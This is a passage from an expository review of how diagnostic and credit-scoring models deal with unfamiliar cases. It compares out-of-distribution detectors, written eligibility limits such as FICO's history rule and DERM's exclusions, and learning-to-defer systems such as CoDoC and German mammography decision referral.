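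Later work has addressed some of these weaknesses. Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, trace the uneven performance of the Mahalanobis distance to large differences in the size of the feature lists, which violate the bell-curve assumption behind the formula. Rescaling every list to the same length reduces the problem. It does not fix the shortage of patients that Roy and colleagues blamed for the poor result in dermatology. A covariance matrix for 512 features has over 260,000 entries, and some conditions had too few cases to estimate it. Other researchers have reduced the number of outliers needed. *Position* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which a few were enough to improve detection by pretrained models.

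### New diseases and wrong body parts on CT

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan built RF-Deep, a detector that screens scans for a network that outlines lung tumours. Training the detector takes about 20 scans of lung cancer and 20 of something else. The network first outlines suspected tumours. RF-Deep then takes four cubes of the scan, each 128 millimetres wide, from around the outlines and collects the network's features from every stage of processing. A random forest, which averages the votes of 1,000 decision trees, uses these features to estimate the probability that the scan is outside the range of the network's training data. The check leaves the network unchanged and adds about half a second or less to an 18-second analysis.

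A detector that looks only around the tumours the network marks has nothing to examine when the network marks none, as happened on about a third of the abdominal scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tried treating the absence of a marked tumour as a warning in itself, since it occurred on fewer than 3 of 98 lung-cancer scans. This raised the AUROC from 93.3% to 95.4% on the chest scans of COVID-negative patients.

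They compared RF-Deep with other scores on four kinds of scan:

| Scans | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance | RF-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, clot in a lung artery | 88.6% | 87.3% | 95.8% |
| Chest, COVID-negative patients | 86.6% | 84.5% | 93.3% |
| Abdomen, kidney cancer | 95.7% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Abdomen, healthy pancreas | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |

The abdominal scans are far out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the training data in obvious ways. The chest scans are near cases, with familiar anatomy and an unfamiliar disease. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* notes that studies define near and far differently, but "near" usually means hard to detect.

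If a network has 500 unrelated features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, familiar scans have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. A scan of the wrong body part might shift every feature by 1, which adds 500 to the squared distance and puts the scan far outside the normal range. A new disease might shift a single feature by 4, which is a large change in that feature but adds only 16 to the squared distance, about half the standard deviation among familiar scans.

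RF-Deep does better on near cases because it learns from its training examples which features to use. It uses the same network features as the Mahalanobis detector in the table, so the advantage comes from the outliers and the random forest. It also detected two kinds of chest scan that were absent from its training data, with an AUROC of 94.7% for active COVID-19 and 97.3% for breast cancer. For these tests, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan averaged several forests, each trained on a different kind of outlier. They recommend this version when a hospital can't predict which kinds of outlier it will encounter.

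The averaged detector did much worse on small findings. When the supposed tumour was under about 4 cubic centimetres, it misclassified 69% of the scans with lung clots and 54% of those from COVID-negative patients. It made no such mistakes on the abdominal scans.

A detector with a good AUROC can also raise many false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 scans sent to the software show a lung clot instead of a tumour. At a threshold that passes 95% of lung-cancer scans, the version of RF-Deep trained on clots would flag eight or nine of the 10, along with about 50 scans that the software could have handled. Roughly six of every seven flagged scans would be false alarms. For misdirected abdominal scans, a hospital could avoid most of these false alarms by setting the threshold to flag fewer scans, because the detector's scores for abdominal and lung-cancer scans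 barely overlap.

### Checking a commercial product from outside

Hospitals usually can't inspect the features of software they buy. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a monitor, built by Stanford researchers, that needs only the product's answer. Five other models examine the same CT scan for bleeding inside the skull. The doctor can rely more on the product's answer if most of them agree with it, and should look more closely if few do.

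The team tested the monitor on over 2,900 scans, with an FDA-cleared commercial product and an open-source model. The monitor missed a wrong answer in 4% of cases. On scans with bleeding, it improved accuracy by up to 38% in relative terms, with false alarms below 1%. On scans without bleeding, it was worthwhile when bleeding was as common as it typically is in emergency departments, but at the lower rates of other wards the extra reviews outweighed the small gain in accuracy.

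This monitor measures how much five models disagree about a scan, rather than how unfamiliar the scan is. It was particularly good at flagging scans that are hard because they are subtle or ambiguous. On an unfamiliar scan, all five models can be wrong in the same way, especially if their training data have the same gaps. The monitor is still useful, because a doctor deciding whether to trust an answer cares about errors of any kind, but its results are weak evidence of how well it would flag diseases that none of the models has seen.

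### Applicants unlike the approved ones

A proposal for lenders also relies on disagreement between models. In *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence*, Chen (2022) trains ten small neural networks on the same borrowers, each from a different random starting point. If the variance of their predictions for an applicant is below 0.001 (a standard deviation of about three percentage points), the lender uses the average prediction. Otherwise the applicant goes to a second stage.

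Testing this required refused applicants with known outcomes, so Chen used a first network to simulate a lender on a public dataset, refusing anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 50%. Chen then trained the ten networks only on the approved borrowers. The networks' predictions disagreed on 5.4% of the test set, and those cases included 96.2% of the people the simulated lender would have refused.

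That is a good result on an easy version of the problem. The simulated lender refused only the riskiest 2% of people, whereas nearly half of the LendingClub applications in Mansouri's data fell below the minimum score. The method also depends on neural networks. Many lenders use logistic regression, where training normally produces the same formula from any starting point. Ten such models would make the same prediction for any given applicant, including the one with 300 months of credit history.

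Chen's second stage uses common knowledge about credit, such as that more late payments should mean a higher risk of default. If the networks all estimate a 30% risk for a similar applicant with fewer late payments, the unfamiliar applicant's risk should be at least 30%. For a lender that refuses anyone above a 10% risk, this stage settled about 90% of the uncertain cases and left 0.3% of all applicants for a person to judge.

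However, all of those settled cases are refusals, because Chen calculates only a minimum for the risk. A maximum would require predictions for even more unusual applicants. The second stage can automatically refuse an unfamiliar person who would have repaid, or send them to a human, but it can never approve them. The minimum is also only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Chen's list of characteristics that raise the risk includes monthly income, which would normally lower it.

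Chen used public data, so the study does not show how a detector would perform at a working lender. Capital One helped to fund the critique by Li and colleagues, and Bayan Bruss of the bank co-wrote it. This suggests the bank is interested in the subject, but not that it screens applicants this way. The population stability index, a common check in the industry, compares whole groups of applicants over time, so it can't identify an unfamiliar individual.

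### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built from a classifier trained only on familiar cases are misconceived, and that better formulas won't fix them. Training rewards a classifier only for finding features that separate the classes it is given. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing, and no other formula applied to those features could have done much better.

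Even where useful features exist, the detector still has to find them. Li and colleagues showed that choosing the right features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But they needed examples of the outliers to choose those features, and the best features for one kind of outlier made detection of other kinds worse.

Confidence scores have a different fault, since a low score can mean that a case is hard as well as that it is unfamiliar. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have several plausible labels. Confidence scores barely separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of around 60%.

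The same objection applies to disagreement between models. As the number of familiar cases grows, the models' parameters become less uncertain and the models tend to agree more, even though there are just as many unfamiliar cases as before. If a lender had ten times as many approved borrowers, Chen's networks could agree more about the people it refuses.

Learning the distribution of the familiar data directly might seem to be the answer, but it gives only half of what is needed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar depend on the ratio

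p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

From familiar data alone, a detector can only estimate how probable a scan is among familiar scans. An unusual-looking tumour and a disease absent from that data may be equally improbable among lung-cancer scans. To tell them apart, the detector also needs information about what unfamiliar scans look like.

One response is that some tests make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that had included one of the model's own training classes among the supposed outliers. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. But the paper presents its finding as adding to the critique rather than refuting it, and it too finds a gap between ordinary detectors and those with access to outliers.

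A stronger reply is to aim the detector only at likely problems. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan describe RF-Deep as a filter for such problems, including scans sent to the wrong software, and hospitals can collect examples of those. Li and colleagues accept that a model can learn an "anything else" class if the examples of that class used in training resemble the outliers the model will meet. In their experiment, a network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognized bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

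Google's results are consistent with this. Rare skin conditions vary, but training on 68 of them helped the network detect 65 others. Outlier exposure is therefore a reasonable choice for known rare skin conditions, and an even better one for scans sent to the wrong model. The case for it is much weaker when a disease closely resembles a common one and the training data contains no similar outliers. Larger models pretrained on more varied images help somewhat, but even the features of the largest model Li and colleagues tested could not fully separate near outliers from familiar images.

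Detection can also conflict with making a model more robust. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure reduced a network's accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, because it had trained the network to have low confidence on a wide range of inputs. A hospital that buys a new scanner usually wants its software to keep working rather than reject every image. RF-Deep worked fairly well on scans from a manufacturer absent from its training data. But when Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan held out scans made with one group of image-reconstruction settings, it wrongly rejected about 43% of them, although all were lung-cancer scans of the kind the software was built to read.

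## The view that people should fix the limits in advance

Confidence thresholds and detectors both use a computed score to identify unfamiliar cases. A simpler approach is to write down beforehand which cases a model may handle. If a hospital never sends children's X-rays to software designed for adults, the software's confidence on those X-rays doesn't matter. Staff can explain such a rule to a patient or an applicant, and an auditor doesn't need the model's probabilities to check whether staff followed it.

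Developers also know things about their training data that are hard to infer from a score. If they collected no photographs of the soles of the feet, they can exclude soles without first testing the model on them.

### Six months of credit history

The practice is oldest in credit scoring. FICO, the company behind one of the two best-known American scores, returns no score unless a person's file has at least six months of credit history and some data reported within the past six months. Without the first condition, a person who had just opened a credit card could get a score before making a payment. The second is meant to ensure that the file reflects the person's current finances. FICO says its research has consistently found that models relying only on sparse or outdated data are worse at predicting repayment.

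By FICO's count, the rule leaves out about 2.5 million people who recently opened their first account. Another 7.4 million have stopped using credit. Their median age is 73, and most have good repayment records. The remaining 8.8 million have lost access to credit, often after financial trouble, and their median age is 43.

FICO argues that the rule does these people little harm. It says newcomers only have to wait, people who have stopped using credit rarely apply for more, and 94% of those who lost access would score 620 or below anyway. But the 94% comes from a benchmark score that FICO built with looser data requirements, the kind of score it calls unreliable. Even if the figure is right, the other 6% comes to more than 500,000 people. FICO also has a commercial interest in defending its criteria, because it sells the score and competes with VantageScore, which accepts shorter and older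 files.

In a second article, FICO argues that having no score can be better than having a low one. Many lenders have procedures for manual underwriting, in which a person reads the file of an applicant who has no score. An applicant with a low score might not get that review. This is a good argument where lenders do read the file, but FICO gives no figures on how often they do.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counts more people without credit scores than FICO does. According to *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025), 7.0 million American adults had no credit record in December 2020, and about 25 million more (9.8% of adults) had a record but no score.

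The bureau has cut its estimate of the number of people without a credit record in 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. Its original data left out files that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The correction raised the number of people with an unscored record by almost as much as it lowered the number with no record. Many people who had been counted as having no record therefore had a file that did not meet the requirements for a score.

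The bureau and FICO report similar numbers of outdated files, at about 15 million and 16.2 million. They differ much more on files with too little information. The bureau counts about 10 million people with such files, while FICO lists only 2.5 million, all of whom recently opened an account. FICO's figure therefore seems narrower, though the dates and scoring models may also differ.

FICO's rule sets a minimum but no maximum, so it excludes a two-month-old file but not an applicant with 300 months of history. It also doesn't depend on whether a lender has experience with similar borrowers. Applicants below LendingClub's own minimum had enough data for a score, although LendingClub lent to none of them. A lender that refuses everyone below a minimum never has to use its own model on them.

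### Which skin lesions a device may assess

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses images of skin lesions that might be cancerous. Staff usually take the images with a smartphone and a magnifying lens called a dermoscope. Hospitals can let DERM discharge patients from the urgent cancer pathway without a clinician reviewing the case, so they rely heavily on the limits placed on its use.

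Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026) exclude patients under 18, as well as rashes and other conditions where cancer is not the concern. Staff must not submit lesions that are ulcerated, previously biopsied, or obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. They also must not submit lesions on the palms, soles, eyes or mucous membranes, or under the nails.

DermaSensor is a handheld device that analyzes light scattered back from a lesion to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient. DermaSensor's *Indications for use, contraindications, warnings, & precautions* restrict it to patients aged 40 or over and exclude lesions more than 15 millimetres wide. Most of the excluded body sites are the same as DERM's, but DermaSensor also excludes the ears and any skin within a centimetre of the eye. The company says it has not assessed the device's performance in these situations.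 The limits therefore show where the company has evidence, and the device might still work well on some of the excluded lesions.

Such lists remove a lot of patients. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, followed 14,500 cases at National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. DERM did not assess 3,575 of them, or about a quarter. A later reply to critics, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, gives the reasons:

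| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Too large for the dermoscope | 786 |
| Open or ulcerated | 693 |
| Hair, tattoos or scars | 588 |
| Network or image-quality problems | 498 |
| Nails, palms, soles or mucous membranes | 435 |
| More than one exclusion | 403 |
| Other | 172 |

Not counting technical problems, the written exclusions removed about a fifth of all cases. A dermatologist reviewed these patients remotely, so they were still assessed, but the exclusions reduced the work DERM could save. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that evaluates treatments for the NHS, cites company data with a similar figure for other hospitals, where about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible for DERM.

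Staff apply most of the exclusions. At the two hospitals, a clinical photographer or healthcare assistant decided whether each lesion was eligible. DERM checks only that an image is of the expected type, shows skin, and is not too dark or blurred. It does not use the patient's age or the lesion's location. These checks would probably not stop a sharp photograph of a mole on the sole of the foot.

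Skin Analytics reports that 786 of the 117,824 lesions sent to DERM in 2025 (0.7%) failed the software's image checks. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports that 208 of the first 1,230 lesions at a Manchester hospital (17%) had images unsuitable for the software. The two figures may cover different problems, but the gap suggests that a hospital shouldn't plan its staffing around the company's average.

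The limits can also change. According to Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2024), the previous version of DERM accepted only images taken through a dermoscope. Version 5 also accepts ordinary close-up photographs, so it can assess lesions that are too large for the lens, which was the most common reason for exclusion at the two hospitals. With these photographs alone, the new version still catches 98% of cancers, but it clears only 51% of benign lesions, compared with 78% using dermoscope images.

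### Rare cancers on eligible skin

A photographer can see that a lesion is on the sole of the foot, but cannot tell that it is a rare cancer. Skin Analytics warns that DERM does not screen for cancers outside its list, such as Merkel cell carcinoma. DermaSensor tells doctors not to use its device on lesions that suggest a rare cancer. A doctor who is not a dermatologist can follow that instruction only by first suspecting the rare cancer, and a doctor who already suspects it has less need of the device. The device's training data included only six "other malignant lesions", according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*.

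In the study of the two hospitals, DERM nevertheless referred most of the rare cancers it assessed. Thomas and colleagues found 19, of which DERM labelled 16 as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, another common skin cancer. These labels were wrong, but they kept the patients on the urgent pathway. DERM reports the most serious condition when a lesion crosses the threshold for more than one, and this caution probably helped. It also makes the result weaker evidence than it looks, because the older version, which assessed 16 of the 19 cancers, flagged more than half of the benign lesions as well.

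DERM labelled the other three benign. Two were deposits of melanoma under the skin with no change on the surface, and a review panel concluded that they had been unsuitable for the service. The third was a lymphoma that was visible on the skin, and the written criteria would not obviously have excluded it.

Exclusion lists don't help with hard cases of a familiar disease either. In Manchester, dermatologists reviewed 311 cases in which DERM had suggested a diagnosis. Four that it had classified as benign turned out to be basal or squamous cell carcinomas, cancers that DERM is designed to detect.

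### Limits based on skin colour

Thomas and colleagues point out that the excluded palms, soles and nails are where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. These patients can still see a dermatologist, but they benefit less from any time DERM saves.

NICE added its own limit by requiring a healthcare professional to review DERM's assessment of anyone with black or brown skin. The company's data showed no missed cancers in this group, but NICE considered there to be too little data to rely on. At the two hospitals, only 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis, and two of those were cancers, one at the earliest stage. NICE reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

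An outside body can impose a rule like this without access to the model, which is an advantage over thresholds and detectors. But someone has to record the relevant fact so that compliance can be checked. Staff in Birmingham recorded no skin type for 63% of the lesions that the older version of DERM assessed, so an auditor could not have used those records to check whether the right patients got a review.

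### What radiology software checks for itself

Radiology software can apply some limits automatically, because scans arrive labeled with details such as the patient's age and the type of view. SmartChest rejects side views and patients of excluded ages. According to the FDA, it also reports how many images it received and how many it processed, so a radiologist can see when it skipped part of an examination.

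Other limits depend on staff to apply them. In 2025 the FDA cleared Annalise Enterprise, which flags five findings on chest X-rays, for patients aged 22 or over. The maker tested its detection of spinal compression fractures only on upright patients, and warns that performance may differ for patients lying on their backs. It gives a similar warning about detecting fluid around the lung in patients lying face down. The clearance summary describes no automatic check of the patient's position, so the radiologist has to notice the position and remember which of the five findings it affects.

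The FDA specifies that a third program, Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, is for adult scans that include the lungs and use contrast dye. A hospital could check for contrast automatically if every scan were labeled correctly, but Wen and colleagues found that this label is often missing. A filter that rejected unlabeled scans would exclude many suitable ones, while accepting them would let unsuitable ones through.

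The rules that route scans to models are also written limits, and they have the same weakness. If someone labels an abdominal scan as a chest scan, every rule based on the label will treat it as one. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's detector works from the image and recognized abdominal scans almost perfectly, so it is a better safeguard against this error than another rule about labels.

DERM's first check also analyses the image to determine whether it shows skin. People wrote that limit, but a classifier enforces it, and Skin Analytics acknowledges that the classifier occasionally rejects a suitable photograph. Hospitals that write a rule may still have to rely on a model to apply it.

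Age and view are also poor measures of how well a patient matches the training data. RADIFY Triage accepts frontal chest films, but 93.7% of its training data came from South Africa, according to the summary that Innolitics reproduces. An American film can meet the input requirements even if its population made up a small part of that data. The software may work well on such films, but the hospital needs local results to find out.

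### What the rules catch and miss

| Rule | Who applies it | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO's minimum history | Scoring software | A two-month-old file | A file far longer than those the lender's model learned from |
| DERM's excluded sites | Photographer or assistant | A mole on the sole | A rare cancer on the arm |
| DermaSensor's age limit | Doctor | A patient aged 30 | A rare cancer in a patient aged 60 |
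| SmartChest's age and view limits | The software | A side view | A frontal film of an adult with an unfamiliar disease |
| Routing by text label | Hospital system | A correctly labelled pelvic film | An abdominal scan labelled as chest |

Written rules work best when the relevant fact is known before any diagnosis or credit decision. A credit bureau knows how old a file is, and a hospital usually knows how old a patient is. A rule based on such a fact takes less work and is more dependable than a detector, which would have to infer the fact from the data. Whether a patient has a new disease isn't known in advance, because recognizing the disease is part of the diagnosis. A hospital that excludes children from a model's use therefore still needs another way to catch unfamiliar diseases in adults.

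### Use outside the label

A limit that depends on staff will sometimes fail. An audit at the two DERM hospitals found that staff had taken a small number of images with a dermoscope that Skin Analytics had not approved. Thomas and colleagues kept these images in their analysis, which makes the results more representative of ordinary use.

Staff can also use software for the wrong purpose, even on suitable patients. SmartChest's maker, for example, warns that an unflagged film may still show fluid or trapped air. A radiologist who treats unflagged films as normal is using a triage tool to rule out disease. Checking the patient's age or the X-ray view would not detect this misuse, because the film is suitable for the software.

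The exclusions at the two hospitals also led to a dispute about the evidence. In a published commentary, Anderson and colleagues objected that DERM had assessed only 75.3% of cases and that the study did not explain in detail what had happened to the rest. If staff had excluded the ambiguous lesions, DERM would look more accurate than it was. In the *Response*, Thomas and colleagues, who include employees of Skin Analytics, answered that all licensed devices have exclusions, which reduce risk by limiting the device to appropriate cases. They also published a breakdown of the reasons for the exclusions.

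That is a fair defence of the exclusions, and most of the reasons for excluding a lesion are visible features, such as size or ulceration, rather than doubts about the diagnosis. But the accuracy figures apply only to eligible lesions. A hospital whose photographers follow the exclusion list less carefully can't assume it will get the same accuracy.

Skin Analytics tries to prevent misuse by requiring that it and the hospital both approve each patient pathway before DERM goes into service. The company leaves decisions about patients to the person responsible for the pathway at the hospital. Consumer apps, which people use on their own skin, have no such intermediary. The *Instructions for Use* for one of these apps, SkinVision, exclude spots under the nails, on mucous membranes and on darker skin types, the last because of "camera limitations". Users have to recognize for themselves that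 their spot is excluded.

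## The view that a case should go to whoever is likelier to be right

When a photographer does not submit a mole on the sole of the foot to DERM, the patient goes to a dermatologist instead, on the assumption that the dermatologist will do better. Confidence thresholds and detectors rest on the same assumption. Supporters of a fourth approach want to test that assumption, because the person who receives a difficult case may be even worse at such cases than the model.

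Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of melanomas without pigment. A model may be inaccurate on these, but if the doctor is even less accurate, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. If the doctor knows a disease well, the model should defer more often than its confidence alone would suggest.

### Two groups of patients

Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of patients from two groups. In group A the model is right 80% of the time and the human reader 70%. In group B the figures are 85% and 95%.

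| Policy | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | 80% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Reader answers everything | 70% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Defer group A, where the model is less certain | 70% | 85% | 77.5% |
| Defer group B, where the reader is better | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |

If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, a threshold that defers half of the cases sends group A to the reader. The result is worse than either the model or the reader working alone. Deferring group B instead raises accuracy by 10 points with the same amount of work for the reader.

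The advantage depends on the reader being better at some cases than others. If the reader were right 95% of the time in both groups, overall accuracy would be 90% with group A deferred and 87.5% with group B deferred, so the confidence threshold would be the better policy.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named their method learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put it in a form that later papers build on. Let h(x) be the model's answer to case x, and let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. Y is the right answer and M is the expert's answer. The goal is to choose h and r together to minimize

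L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(X) ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 0} + 1{M ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The model's errors count on the cases it answers, and the expert's errors count on the rest. The best rule is to defer when

P(M = Y | x) ≥ max_k P(Y = k | x)

Under this view, a case x should go to the expert when the expert's chance of being right on cases like x is higher than the chance that the most probable diagnosis is right. Chow's rule uses a constant in place of the expert's chance. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches coincide when the decision-maker has the same loss on every case. An expert who has information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history, can beat even a perfect model.

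To learn the rule, Mozannar and Sontag give the network one extra output, "defer", alongside the K diagnoses. The training loss for each case is

−log p(right diagnosis) − 1{M = Y} · log p(defer)

so training rewards deferral only on cases that the expert got right. If the expert is right with probability q, the ideal network gives diagnosis k a probability of P(Y = k | x) / (1 + q) and "defer" a probability of q / (1 + q). In group B, the top diagnosis gets 0.85 / 1.95 = 0.44 and "defer" gets 0.95 / 1.95 = 0.49, so the system defers. In group A the values are 0.47 and 0.41, and the model answers.

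Developers could instead train one model to diagnose and another to predict when the expert will be right, then compare their outputs. With unlimited data and flexible models, this leads to the same rule as joint training, but joint training can do better with less data because the network can concentrate on cases the expert finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who could recognize five of ten kinds of object and guessed at the others. With 2,000 training photographs, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate models. However, a network specialized in this way may be a poor substitute when the expert is away.

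The model's uncertainty can still help. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) adds an estimate of it to the method. In a test on detecting fluid around the lung, the resulting system deferred 36% of patients, while the version without the estimate had to defer 69% to reach the same F1 score.

Much of this early evidence comes from simulated experts. Madras and colleagues used a second network with extra information as the expert, and in one test they reversed 30% of its answers for some groups. The best combination of model and expert still beat either alone. This shows that the method can exploit differences in skill, but not that doctors and models differ in ways the method can learn.

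### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain the software they buy. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed a system called CoDoC that leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. It was mainly the work of Google and DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2023. CoDoC works as follows:

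1. The developers collect tuning cases that the diagnostic model was not trained on. For each case they record the model's score, the clinician's past decision and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result. CoDoC never needs the image.
2. They choose a cutoff above which the model's score counts as a diagnosis of disease.
3. From the tuning cases, CoDoC estimates how well the clinician and the model each do at every score. It smooths these estimates, because few cases have exactly the same score.
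4. It calculates the clinician's advantage over the model at each score. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much a missed disease matters compared with a false alarm.
5. It defers at scores where the advantage is positive. Typically, CoDoC accepts the model's answer at very low and very high scores and sends those in between to the clinician.

Suppose 100 tuning cases have scores near 0.3, which the model classifies as normal, and eight of them turn out to be cancer, so the model makes eight errors. If the clinician missed two of the cancers and recalled five healthy women, the clinician made seven errors, only one fewer. But if a missed cancer counts as much as ten false alarms, the totals are 80 for the model and 25 for the clinician, and CoDoC should defer to the clinician.

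The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. The study counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including some that nobody found at screening, so all the detection rates are fairly low.

| Policy | Cancers caught | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
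| CoDoC and two readers, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC and two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

At the last setting, the number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam. Dvijotham and colleagues reported a 25% reduction in false alarms, although the rounded figures in the table imply about 20%. The more sensitive setting raised false alarms from 3.9% to 4.9% of women without cancer. Its specificity still counted as no worse than that of double reading, because the study used a margin of five percentage points. That margin is generous for a screening program, where losing five points of specificity would more than double the false alarms.

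In a test on exams from NYU Langone Health, a different model cleared only 70.0% of women without cancer, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. CoDoC cleared 90.9% and matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%. The model probably helped because a model with many false alarms can still be reliable when its score is very low. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity figures are imprecise.

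The tuberculosis results are less favourable. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial products on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, using half for tuning and half for testing. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points over the software alone for three products, but brought no significant gain for the two most accurate. Even when the team tuned it on the test cases, with up to ten separate deferral regions, it barely helped. The radiologists were not much better than these two products at any range of scores. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before setting up a deferral system.

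All of these results come from past cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe the research as "purely theoretical". CoDoC seems to have remained a research tool, but in 2025 *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applied the idea to staging liver fibrosis. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early disease. The combined system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92% on its test sets.

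### Decision referral in German breast screening

A similar idea has come closer to clinical use. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed decision referral. The software classifies exams below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. Unlike an ordinary confidence rule, decision referral sets both thresholds according to the combined accuracy of the software and the radiologist. Vara, the Berlin company mentioned earlier, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

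On 82,851 exams from two sites that the software had not seen in training, the software alone was less accurate than a single radiologist. It caught 84.6% of cancers, compared with the radiologist's 87.2%, and cleared 91.3% of normal exams, compared with 93.4%. In the simulation, decision referral raised the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 percentage point, while the software correctly cleared 63% of exams by itself. A model that is less accurate than a radiologist overall can therefore still improve the radiologist's results if it handles the right cases.

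Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers the screening program had found. Any cancer that both original radiologists missed was absent from the data, so the study can't show whether the software would have missed it too. They also assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept every warning about a suspicious exam.

The study that followed, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women in ordinary screening at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

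However, PRAIM tested the software as an adviser. It labelled 57% of exams as normal, but radiologists still read them all. When a radiologist judged a highly suspicious exam normal, the software displayed a warning. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. This is good evidence that the upper threshold finds cancers radiologists overlook, but the earlier simulation's assumption that they would accept every warning was wrong.

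The evidence for letting the software clear exams alone is weaker, because Eisemann and colleagues only modelled it. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams labelled normal in the software group, or about one in 7,700. The software would have missed these without a human reading. Eisemann and colleagues' model still predicted a detection rate 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. Radiologists decided for each exam whether to use the software, so even the measured differences could partly reflect which exams they chose. Vara's 2026 certificate nevertheless lets its software clear exams alone.

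### Recorded decisions and changing readers

Learning to defer requires past cases with both a human decision and a known outcome. Breast screening suits this well because the programs record each reader's decision and follow the women for years. Dermatology is harder because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion they consider harmless, so its true diagnosis may stay uncertain. The records become less useful once the system is in service, because nobody reads the cases that the model answers.

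The rule may also have to work with people whose decisions were not in the tuning data. On the English mammograms, Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every such reader, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity.

A reader's accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, November 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity was 83% early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. If the reader in the two-group example tires and their accuracy in group B falls from 95% to 80%, deferring that group gives an overall accuracy of 80%, and the clinic would do better to let the model answer every case.

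Mou and colleagues therefore make the expert's chance of being right depend on time. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each part of the day. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, including whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known outcome. On chest X-rays, both versions raised the average area under the curve from 0.79 to 0.84. But the radiologist was simulated, and the team exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

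Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the usual pattern of fatigue. In a separate test on everyday photographs, withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered the recurrent version's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. This is encouraging for hospitals, where the outcome of a scan may not be known for months. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but a system that rarely defers gets little feedback. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use such records to monitor staff.

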